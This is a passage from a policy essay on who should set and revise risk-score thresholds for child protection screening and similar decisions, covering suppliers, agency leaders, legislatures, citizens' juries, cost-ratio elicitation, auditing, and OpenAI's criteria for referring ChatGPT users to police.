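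The duty needs limits, because a list of every decision in a large software project would hide the few that matter. Choices that barely change anyone's ranking can stay in the technical documentation. Rudner's advice still applies to the rest. He thought that scientists who made such judgements unconsciously left part of their method "scientifically out of control", and wanted them to state precisely which judgements they were making.

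Consulting the agency is not always enough. Karaca advises developers to set the penalties according to how much risk the model's intended users can tolerate. In the credit example the user is the bank, so developers can leave out the harm to refused applicants, as the lender's cost table described earlier does. Managers at a child protection agency choose between other people's losses, whereas the doctor in Jeffrey's example chooses on behalf of one child who faces both risks.

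## Who has a legitimate claim to set the threshold?

A child protection agency sets a threshold on behalf of people who can still disagree, after seeing the same evidence, about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Whatever threshold it picks, some of them will think it is wrong, and they need a reason to accept it anyway.

Whether someone has a legitimate claim to set the threshold depends on who they are and how they decide. The decision-maker needs authority that the public has granted and can take back. They must also give reasons that the losing side can examine and challenge. And they should have little to gain or lose personally from where the threshold falls, just as a judge should not try a relative's case.

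Applying the same cut-off to everyone does not justify the cut-off. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, follows Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman in distinguishing two ways a decision can be arbitrary. Officials may apply the rules inconsistently, or nobody may be able to justify the rule, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Software fixes only the inconsistency. The chapter adds that governments owe people good reasons because they hold a monopoly over certain decisions. A family can't take its case to a different child protection agency, for example. Narayanan uses a Dutch case to show what can happen when people have no chance to challenge a decision. Officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government.

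### Suppliers and the agencies that buy from them

Developers know better than anyone how each threshold changes the error rates, and an agency new to risk models may not know where to start. But the people who bear the errors never gave developers any authority to choose the threshold. Developers also have a stake in the choice. A developer that fears blame for a death will prefer a low threshold, since the agency pays for the extra investigations and families bear the burden of them.

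In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that governments often unknowingly give suppliers the power to set thresholds. When an American agency makes a rule that changes how it treats people, administrative law often requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its choice. When it buys software, it follows purchasing rules on matters like price and competition. If the software already contains a decision about whom to investigate, the supplier has made policy without public debate. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to follow a public, reasoned process whenever a system's design settles a policy question.

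The supplier may make policy without intending to. According to the textbook chapter, programmers who turn a vague policy into code have to fill the gaps themselves. If a policy tells staff to investigate "high-risk" families, whoever writes the code decides what "high" means.

Illinois had a more basic problem with a system it bought. The probabilities were so inflated that the state's child welfare department could not have set a meaningful threshold. In December 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the system had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent probability of death or injury. The department dropped the system after the director complained that it was not predicting the worst cases.

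Mulligan and Bamberger's argument is strongest when an agency buys a system carelessly. An agency can use the contract to require calibrated probabilities and error rates from the supplier, and then choose the threshold itself. That removes the supplier from the decision, but agency leaders have their own stakes in it.

### Agency leaders and the politics of blame

Agency leaders answer to elected officials, know how many investigators they have and can correct a mistake quickly. They can also move a threshold without telling anyone. Reuters reported in 2018 that US immigration authorities had altered a risk tool in 2017 so that it recommended detention for everyone it assessed. Officers could still overrule the tool, but the change had turned a risk assessment into a detention policy without public debate.

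Leaders also have a large personal stake, because the public hears about a child who dies after abuse was missed but usually not about a needless investigation. Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old boy in the London borough of Haringey, died of abuse in 2007 although social workers, doctors and police had seen him many times. The case caused a national outcry when it became public in November 2008, and within weeks a government minister announced on live television that he was removing Haringey's head of children's services. English councils' applications for court orders to take children into care rose from about 6,500 in the year to March 2009 to about 8,800 the following year, according to Cafcass, the body that represents children in such cases.

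The speed of the increase suggests that many English councils lowered their threshold for going to court, since parents can't have become a third more dangerous in a year. Teachers and neighbours may have reported more families, but councils decide whether to apply. The old threshold may have been too high, since most of the children's guardians whom Cafcass surveyed considered the applications justified. Whether or not it was, publicity about one death seems to have moved the threshold across England without anyone explaining why the cost ratio should change. Mansell found that similar cases had driven New Zealand's threshold.

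Blame can shift a leader's threshold considerably. In the earlier example, a missed child counts as 50 units of harm and a needless investigation as 5, so the ratio is 10 and the threshold is 9.1 percent. Suppose a leader adds another 50 for the damage a missed child would do to their own career, and notices only half of the burden on safe families. The ratio is then 100 to 2.5, or 40, and the threshold falls to 2.4 percent. Among families right at the threshold, the agency now investigates 40 safe families for each endangered child it finds, instead of 10.

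But a leader short of staff has to raise the threshold, and American constitutional law makes it legally safer to leave a child at home than to remove one too soon. A risk score can also change which mistakes look blameworthy. If a child dies after the agency closed a report with a score of 19, journalists will ask why it ignored the warning, whereas a death after a score of 9 looks like bad luck. A leader may therefore care more about whether the threshold is easy to defend than about where it should be.

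### Caseworkers and police officers

Frontline staff see things that a form leaves out. The textbook chapter describes an assessor who recorded that a disabled person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. Anyone with common sense who read the file would have noticed the absurdity, but software that calculates a level of care from the answers would not.

This is a good reason to let staff override a score, but not to let each of them choose a threshold, because a family's chance of an investigation would then depend on who answered the phone. Staff also have their own interests. An overworked investigator has a reason to close cases, and one who fears being named in a newspaper has a reason to open them.

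### Legislatures and courts

A legislature has the clearest authority to set the threshold. Its members debate in public, voters can remove them, and they already influence the threshold by deciding how many investigators the agency can afford. Narayanan argues that trade-offs between groups require political debate because no neutral answer exists, and holding such debates is a legislature's job.

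Legislators tend to avoid setting the threshold. Bambauer and Zarsky describe an "abdication problem", in which lawmakers promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without saying which should give way when they conflict. Officials then have to choose, and critics can condemn any choice in hindsight. A 2018 California law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment described the levels of risk in words, without giving probabilities. Voters rejected it in a 2020 referendum. Legislators also read the same headlines as agency leaders. Families under investigation are often poor and have little influence on elections, and endangered children can't vote.

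Courts are better protected from the pressure of news coverage, and they give written reasons after hearing both sides. But they see a biased sample of errors. Parents whose child has been removed can appeal, but if the agency closes a report about a child who is in danger, nobody brings a case, at least until the child is badly hurt. Judges have also avoided naming probabilities. They are better placed to enforce outer limits, such as a ban on removing a child because of a score alone, than to choose between thresholds A and B.

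An elected body, such as a county council for a local agency, has the best claim to decide how many needless investigations are worth accepting to reach one more child. The agency can then convert that ratio into a cutoff score, since it has the data and knows how well its investigations work. News coverage could still influence the decision, but politicians who wanted to change the ratio after a child's death would have to do so openly.

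### The people at risk, and people chosen by lot

People who may suffer either error have the strongest claim to be heard, but they can't also set the threshold. A father who knows he has never hurt his child gains nothing from being investigated, while a woman whose nephew died after the agency closed a report may want it to visit every family. Wrongly investigated parents can also take part more easily than missed children can. At threshold B, the parents in 415 safe families can describe what an investigation did to them, but the 15 missed children are still at home and the agency doesn't know who they are. Adults who survived abuse as children can only partly speak for them.

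In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues reported on workshops with 83 people, including families with experience of child welfare services, agency employees and other service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system that would use them. Their discomfort is consistent with the mostly negative responses in the study by Stapleton and colleagues. Caseworkers may be less hostile, since those Wildeman studied did not object to such tools in principle. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American adults thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions.

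These studies mainly cover whether people want such a tool and how much they trust the people behind it. None of them measured how many needless investigations people would accept to reach one more endangered child, so they don't provide a ratio for weighing one harm against the other. They do suggest that an agency may underestimate the harm of a needless investigation. Parents who expect an investigation to end in removal will find even a brief visit frightening, and some may avoid asking for help afterwards.

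Citizens chosen at random, like a jury, have little personal stake and can listen to both sides. Their views can change when they hear about both errors. In 2008, Charlotte Paul and colleagues described a panel of 11 New Zealand women in their forties who considered whether the government should offer mammograms to all women their age. After hearing the evidence, all but one voted against it. Each of them faced both errors herself, though, so the question was easier than deciding how to divide harm between parents and children.

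Voters can't elect or remove a randomly selected panel. The panel may also include nobody who has been through an investigation. If 5 percent of adults in a county have, a random panel of 20 will include none of them about 36 percent of the time. It is better suited to advising an elected body than to replacing it.

### A company's threshold for calling the police

Private companies make similar decisions with even less public authority. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may be planning violence, and has to decide when to tell the police. A needless referral exposes the user's private messages and may bring officers to their door, while a missed one may lead to other people's deaths.

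On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier without telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

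O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers who examined it saw a breach of the company's rules but not the "credible and imminent planning" they required for a referral.

OpenAI had already loosened that requirement, apparently before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago" because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. OpenAI said it would refer the same account under the new criteria. Evidently nobody had applied them to this account, which OpenAI had closed when the old ones were in force. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening the criteria and to reassess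 the thresholds at which its software flags conversations. These thresholds matter at least as much as the criteria, because they determine which conversations reviewers see.

OpenAI does poorly on all three conditions for legitimacy. According to the textbook chapter, private companies have no general legal duty to give a rational basis for their decisions, partly because dissatisfied customers can in theory go elsewhere. A user who dislikes OpenAI's policy can switch to another chatbot, but the people a user might attack have no such option.

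The company's reasons are also hard to examine. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that investigators grade serious cases using "structured criteria". OpenAI doesn't publish those criteria. Its policy lets users appeal against a ban but mentions no appeal against a referral to the police. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the chats to the provincial government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI says it is cooperating with the police investigation, but without the chats the public can't judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable.

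OpenAI's stake in the decision is large and one-sided. In September 2026 British Columbia sued it for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A harmless user whom the company reports may never find out why the police called, and the mistake is much less likely to make the news. A company in that position has an incentive to report more people than it should.

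We can't tell from the published figures whether it does. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). With hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million users. But the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to charges or proved groundless. Without those figures, nobody can tell how many extra referrals the looser criteria produced or how many attacks they prevented.

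One referral that OpenAI cited as evidence of success shows how hard the counting would be. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. If the plans were real, the referral may have saved a child. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, the man could not examine all the evidence behind the referral.

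### What the law asks of whoever sets the threshold

Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that would move part of this decision to a public body. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission. The commission would have to publish guidelines on when online services should tell the national police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It would have to take account of free expression, equality and privacy. The bill's wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so the commission could recommend a lower threshold than OpenAI's.

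A commission like this would have authority from Parliament and no revenue at risk, although it could still face public blame after an attack. Companies would also have to publish any criteria they have for notifying the police, and statistics on their notifications, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). But the bill doesn't require anyone to say how many needless referrals are worth accepting to prevent one attack.

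An opinion article in the Epoch Times about Canada's Bill C-34 predicts that vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will lead companies to watch users more closely and report more of them. The danger is real, though lawsuits over missed attacks already create it. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill's transparency rules require companies to disclose their policies and statistics, not to report incidents. The bill would also require a milder response when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. The chatbot would have to stop and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available.

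C-34 was still a bill in October, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the Charter rights the bill affects. DLA Piper expects that the rules could take years to come into force even if Parliament acts quickly.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers some of the public systems described earlier. Its high-risk category includes tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and tools for triaging emergency patients. It doesn't name tools for screening child protection reports, though some may count as tools for deciding who gets essential public services. Suppliers must reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, document certain design trade-offs for regulators and tell customers how accurate the system is. Before using such a system, a public body must assess who could be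 harmed and how people can complain.

An agency could do all this without publishing its threshold. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the 144-page Act sets neither minimum requirements nor priorities among its obligations. Police systems go into a section of the EU's register that the public can't see. The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses like these. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use, such as VioGén, comply.

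A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave US federal agencies a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a route of appeal for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, counties and cities that run most police forces and child protection agencies. Some states have their own rules. Bambauer and Zarsky cite a 2019 Idaho law that opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to the public and lets defendants see how a tool calculated their score.

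| Rule | Who it covers | Must anyone publish the threshold? | Must anyone justify the cost ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Social media, chatbots and some other online services | Yes, any criteria for notifying the police | No |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | No | No, but suppliers must document some trade-offs for regulators |
| White House memorandum | Federal agencies | No | No |
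| Idaho's 2019 law | Pretrial risk tools | Only if it appears in the tool's records | No |

Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring agencies to publish the threshold and what happened to the people just above it. Anyone could then estimate the relative weight the threshold gives the two kinds of error, and an agency that disliked the estimate would have to explain it or change the threshold.

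## How should a threshold be set, checked and revised?

A county council that has to set a cost ratio for its child protection agency needs to know how each threshold would affect each party. *Fairness On The Ground*, by a team at Facebook, recommends that an organisation first list a system's costs and benefits and the people they affect, then choose openly between those costs, and afterwards check whether the system delivers the chosen balance. Without an open choice, a software default may determine the threshold. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program that finds the best threshold for any cost ratio a user enters. If the user enters none, the program assumes a ratio of 1 and picks the threshold with the highest accuracy.

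### Counts instead of accuracy

People make fewer mistakes about risk when they see counts of people. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) asked 329 medical and psychology students how many people with a positive test were infected. The students answered correctly 36.2 percent of the time with counts and 21.6 percent with odds and likelihood ratios. The most common error with counts was to give the test's sensitivity instead. A councillor who made that error about threshold B would think that 85 percent of the families under investigation had a child in danger, when the true figure is 17 percent. Professional experience does little to prevent such errors, since *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found that health professionals understand sensitivity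 and specificity poorly.

Nearly two thirds of the students failed even with counts, so agency staff should do the arithmetic and show councillors the result. *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tested ways of doing this on 483 people, using predictions of reoffending. Replacing terms like "false positive" with plain descriptions improved understanding, and flow charts were the most useful diagrams. A flow chart for threshold B would split 1,000 reports into 500 that the agency investigates and 500 that it closes. The investigated reports would then split into 85 children in danger and 415 safe families, and the closed reports into 15 and 485. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) pairs flow charts with bar charts and reports that showing the totals helps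 people compare two options.

Councillors also need to know what an investigation involves and how much harm it prevents. Otherwise one may picture a short visit and another the removal of a child, and their ratios will not be comparable.

### Asking people for a cost ratio

The simplest method is to ask people how many needless investigations would be as bad as missing one endangered child. Many people answer such questions by calling the errors equal. In surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, 63 percent said that convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one were equally bad, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*. Taken literally, that answer means a ratio of 1, which would require courts to convict anyone more likely guilty than not. Probably few respondents want that, but mock jurors who gave this answer were more likely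 to convict, so it had some meaning. When 575 Americans chose such a ratio for risk tools in criminal justice, they accepted more false positives than false negatives, though their ratios were lower than those built into existing tools.

Paired choices are easier because nobody has to name a number. Suppose the staff add threshold C, between A and B, which reaches 73 endangered children and leads to 277 needless investigations. Moving from A to C adds about 7.5 needless investigations for each additional child reached, and moving from C to B adds 11.5. Someone who prefers C to both A and B therefore puts the highest acceptable ratio of needless investigations to additional children reached between 7.5 and 11.5.

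Researchers on cancer screening use a more elaborate version called a discrete choice experiment. Participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical tests, and researchers infer from these choices how much weight participants give to features such as false positives and deaths (*Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*). Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave members of the British public choices of this kind that compared what would happen to a population with and without screening, in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*.

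The results depend on who is answering. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports a choice experiment on bowel cancer screening in which the median patient would accept 4,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, and the median professional 1,250. To find one more case of polyps, the median patient would accept only 22. Much of the difference between cancer and polyps arises because cancer is rarer, with an assumed prevalence of 0.2 percent. The difference is much smaller in percentage points. For a 10-point gain in sensitivity, patients would let specificity fall by 85 points for cancer and 55 for polyps. An agency that asks about percentages and converts the answers could end up with a ratio that nobody would accept if it were stated as a number of families.

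People may also change their minds when they imagine suffering the error themselves. Nicholas Scurich asked more than 500 American adults which mistake by a criminal court was worse as a matter of policy, and then which they would personally rather endure. Over 25 percent effectively reversed their preference, according to the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015).

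In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed parents and social workers about a tool modelled on Allegheny's and found no difference between them. But they spoke to only four parents and eight social work students, and for ethical reasons they excluded parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system. They also asked about fairness between groups, not about a cost ratio. The interviews are more useful as a warning about method, because participants understood the same question in three different ways and struggled to compare cases that differed in many respects. They agreed unanimously on which case deserved priority in only one of 14 pairs.

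The wording of the question can also change which error people choose to prevent. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, told people that a policy would let some people escape a punishment they deserved and make others suffer unfairly, and that its designers could prevent only one of these mistakes. Sixty percent chose to prevent the escapes. When other participants read that both mistakes had already happened and only one could be fixed, 29 percent chose to deal with the people who had escaped, and the rest chose to help those who had suffered unfairly. Rude and Shaddy attribute the shift to innocent people becoming more vivid once the harm has occurred. A missed child is also innocent, so the effect at a hotline may be different. But councillors who hear about a recent death in detail, and about needless investigations only as a statistic,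 will probably choose a higher ratio than councillors who hear both as stories.

Deliberation gives people time to work out what they think. In a citizens' jury, a method that Ned Crosby developed in the 1970s, a broadly representative group spends several days hearing experts and discussing a question. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* describes the method as particularly suitable for public bodies that have to make value judgements. Opinions can change a lot, as they did in the jury described in *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer*, which considered whether a health service should discourage a blood test for men aged 55 to 69. All the male jurors favoured the test beforehand, and only 12 percent did afterwards. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste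 and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British juries that considered a more technical trade-off. The jury on the blood test, like the New Zealand panel on mammograms, had an easier question than a jury on the hotline would have.

An agency could combine these methods by collecting paired choices privately before and after the discussion, with the question worded both ways. It should publish the whole spread of answers, since an average would hide how much people disagree.

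### When the two sides give different ratios

Suppose parents' advocates choose a ratio of 4 and children's advocates choose 20. Under the cost formula, the parents' advocates would investigate at a probability of 20 percent or higher, and the children's advocates at 4.8 percent or higher. In the table, total harm is the number of needless investigations plus the ratio times the number of missed children.

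| Threshold | Endangered children the agency misses | Needless investigations | Total harm at a ratio of 4 | Total harm at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (parents' advocates' choice) | 50 | 130 | 330 | 1,130 |
| 14% (A) | 40 | 180 | 340 | 980 |
| 10% (C) | 27 | 277 | 385 | 817 |
| 6% (B) | 15 | 415 | 475 | 715 |
| 4.8% (children's advocates' choice) | 11 | 485 | 529 | 705 |

The two sides agree about 606 of the 1,000 families and disagree about the other 394, whose probability lies between 4.8 and 20 percent. Of those 394 families, 39 have a child in danger.

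The result of averaging depends on how people express their views. The average of 4 and 20 is 12, which favours B over A. Suppose the advocates had instead stated the harm of a needless investigation as a fraction of the harm of missing a child. Their answers would be 0.25 and 0.05, which average 0.15. That is equivalent to a ratio of 6.7, which favours A. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the children's advocates said 100 instead of 20, the average ratio would rise to 52 and the threshold would fall below 2 percent.

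Voting is less vulnerable to exaggeration. When members vote on a single scale, the middle member's ratio usually wins, so a member who already wants a high ratio gains nothing by naming a higher one. Voting works badly when a panel is split into two blocs. On a panel of 11, six members who want a ratio of 4 would outvote five who want 20, and replacing one of the six could move the threshold from 20 percent to 4.8 percent.

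In a bargain, each side might give up the same share of what it has at stake. The parents' advocates count 199 more units of harm at the other side's chosen threshold than at their own, and the children's advocates count 425 more. At threshold C, the parents' advocates accept 55 of their units, or 28 percent, and the children's advocates accept 112 of theirs, or 26 percent, so the shares are nearly equal. Real bargains also depend on power. If the old threshold stays in force until the two sides agree, a side that prefers it can keep it in place by withholding agreement.

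Another approach is to limit each kind of error, regardless of the total. For every 1,000 reports, the council might allow the agency to investigate at most 300 families needlessly and miss at most 30 endangered children. Threshold C meets both limits, while A results in too many missed children and B in too many needless investigations. If the limits were 200 and 20, no threshold would meet both, and the council would need a better model or a milder response to the families in dispute.

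The council can also ask each side which ratios it would accept. Suppose the parents' advocates would tolerate any ratio up to 10, and the children's advocates any ratio down to 8. Both could accept a threshold between 9.1 and 11.1 percent, a range that includes C. Limits and tolerable ranges are the best place to start because people can state them without pretending to know an exact ratio. Where the ranges don't overlap, the council has to decide against one side and explain why. If the agency must choose a model before the dispute is settled, it can use a method from Flores and colleagues that averages a model's performance over a limited range of cost ratios, here 4 to 20.

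### Why the agency's own figures mislead

The agency can test a threshold before anybody acts on it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates clinical care, calls this shadow mode. The software records what it would have recommended, but nobody follows it. Clinicians who did not design the process then judge a sample of cases, with extra cases from near the cut-off. The framework treats disagreement among them as a sign that the rules are unclear and keeps it on record. It suggests collecting at least a few hundred cases for each process and hospital unit, but describes this as a working minimum that nobody has validated.

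After launch, the figures become harder to interpret because investigations change what happens to families. Suppose the agency adopts threshold C, and investigations fully protect 80 percent of the endangered children they reach. Of the 73 endangered children in the 350 investigated families, about 15 still come to harm, or roughly 4 per 100 families. In the 650 families left alone, 27 children come to harm, which is about the same rate. An auditor who compared the two groups would conclude that the score was worthless, although 73 of the 100 endangered children were in the families it flagged. A new model trained on these records would rate high-scoring families as no more dangerous than the rest.

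The agency's records can also make a model look better than it is. Nobody visits the 650 families, so the agency learns about a missed child only if somebody reports the family again or the child is badly hurt. If it hears about nine of the 27 missed children, it will calculate that it found 89 percent of the endangered children, when it found 73 percent.

One remedy is to review a random sample of the reports the agency would otherwise close. If reviewers found eight endangered children in 200 such reports, the agency could estimate that it missed between 11 and 50 per 1,000 reports. It would have to continue the reviews for several years to narrow that range. The reviews also burden families who are almost all safe. Reviewers could begin with records and a call to the child's school, and visit only if something worried them, though they would then overlook some well-hidden abuse. Taking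 extra cases from just below the threshold, as *ClinGuard* recommends, is the best way to learn whether the threshold is in the right place. But the agency must then give those cases less weight when it estimates the total number of missed children, because they are riskier than most closed reports.

Records from outside the agency also help. The Colorado trial used hospital visits for injuries, which do not depend on whether a caseworker opened a file. However, parents who stop taking a child to the doctor after an investigation will look safer in hospital data than they are.

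None of this measures how much harm an investigation prevents. To estimate that, the agency could compare families on either side of the threshold, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did in Allegheny County, or use a lottery to decide which families very close to the threshold to investigate. A lottery is easiest to justify for these families because the agency's own cost ratio implies that investigating them is about as good as leaving them alone. Some families not chosen would still have endangered children, so the agency would need to investigate immediately if it received a new report about any of them.

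### What the agency owes the people it gets wrong

Even if everyone accepts threshold C, for every 1,000 reports 277 safe families go through an investigation they didn't need and 27 endangered children get no help. Families under investigation should at least learn that a score influenced the decision, which records it used and how the case ended. In domestic violence work, this notice may have to wait, since telling a violent man that police consider him dangerous could put his partner at risk.

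The visit is usually over by the time anyone hears an appeal. An appeal is still worthwhile if it corrects the family's records, because a wrong entry or a needless investigation could otherwise raise their next score. A teacher whose report the agency closed, or a woman whom police rated as low-risk, should also be able to appeal to someone new to the case.

The agency can also make its mistakes less harmful. When a report doesn't suggest immediate danger, the agency could start with a phone call or a scheduled visit. This reduces the burden on safe families, but it gives an abusive parent time to coach a child or hide evidence, so it suits a report about missed school better than one about bruises.

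Compensation would make the agency bear part of the burden that a low threshold puts on safe families. If it paid $200 to every safe family it investigated, moving from A to B would cost it an extra $47,000 per 1,000 reports. In practice the agency would have to pay every family whose case it closed without finding anything, including some abusive parents who had fooled the investigator. Paying only these families would also give the agency a financial reason to raise the threshold and miss more children. A child who comes to harm after the agency wrongly closes a report should therefore have a claim to compensation too.

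### When to reopen the decision

A threshold that was right when it was set can become wrong as circumstances change. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) points out that thresholds chosen only for predictive performance, such as a target sensitivity, do not respond to changes in how a service operates. An agency might keep the same threshold after losing half its investigators, even though most of the families it flags would then wait weeks for a visit. The agency should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a review. For threshold C, the list of triggers might look like this.

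| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Of 100 families just above the threshold, fewer than 5 or more than 16 have a child in danger | Correct the scores and keep the cost ratio |
| The agency adopts a new model or a new source of data | Return to shadow mode |
| A backlog develops, or staff override many more scores than before | Find out why, and publish the cost ratio that actual decisions now imply |
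| Investigations prevent much less harm than the agency assumed | Recalculate the threshold |
| The agency exceeds a limit on missed children or needless investigations | Return the decision to the council |
| Three years pass | Ask people for their cost ratios again |

If the scores were accurate, about 10 of the 100 families would have a child in danger, and chance would put the number outside the range of 5 to 16 less than one time in 20.

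Cost ratios need updating because attitudes change. *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* compared four surveys from 1985 to 2006 and found that respondents increasingly rejected Blackstone's view that wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals. The surveys covered different countries, so national differences may explain part of the trend.

A child's death is deliberately not on the list. A death should always lead to an inquiry into that case, which may reveal a fault in the model or in how staff used it. But a council that chose threshold C knew that the agency would miss about 27 endangered children per 1,000 reports. One death, however terrible, is not evidence that this rate has risen, and lowering the threshold in response would repeat what English councils seem to have done after Peter Connelly's death.

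### Objections to the procedure

A citizens' jury, a trial in shadow mode and an independent review could easily take a year, and children are in danger in the meantime. The agency can shorten this by running the jury and the trial at the same time, and it can use an interim threshold that expires on a fixed date. Later changes should be quicker, because staff can recalculate the threshold for a new model without asking everyone for a new cost ratio.

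Capture is a more serious worry. Whoever runs the procedure chooses the witnesses, the wording and the options, and a panel cannot choose an option it isn't shown. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* presents a tool for evaluating citizens' juries. The researchers tried it on an Australian jury about AI in healthcare that they had run themselves, but an outside assessor would have been more convincing. An agency can also let each side choose half of the witnesses and publish everything the panel saw. Parents under investigation and adults who survived abuse rarely have well-funded organisations behind them, so the council should pay for their advocates.

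Some people will refuse to take part because they think the agency should not score families at all. Parents' advocates who name a ratio of 4 may seem to accept the scoring and help the agency defend it. The council can partly meet this objection by letting the panel recommend "no score" and telling it how many errors staff make without one. If the model reduced both kinds of error, that would be a good argument for using it, but it would not answer a parent who objects to any search of old welfare and jail records. If the council abandoned the model for that reason, it could still publish guidance on how much danger justifies a visit, and review a random sample of the reports that screeners close.
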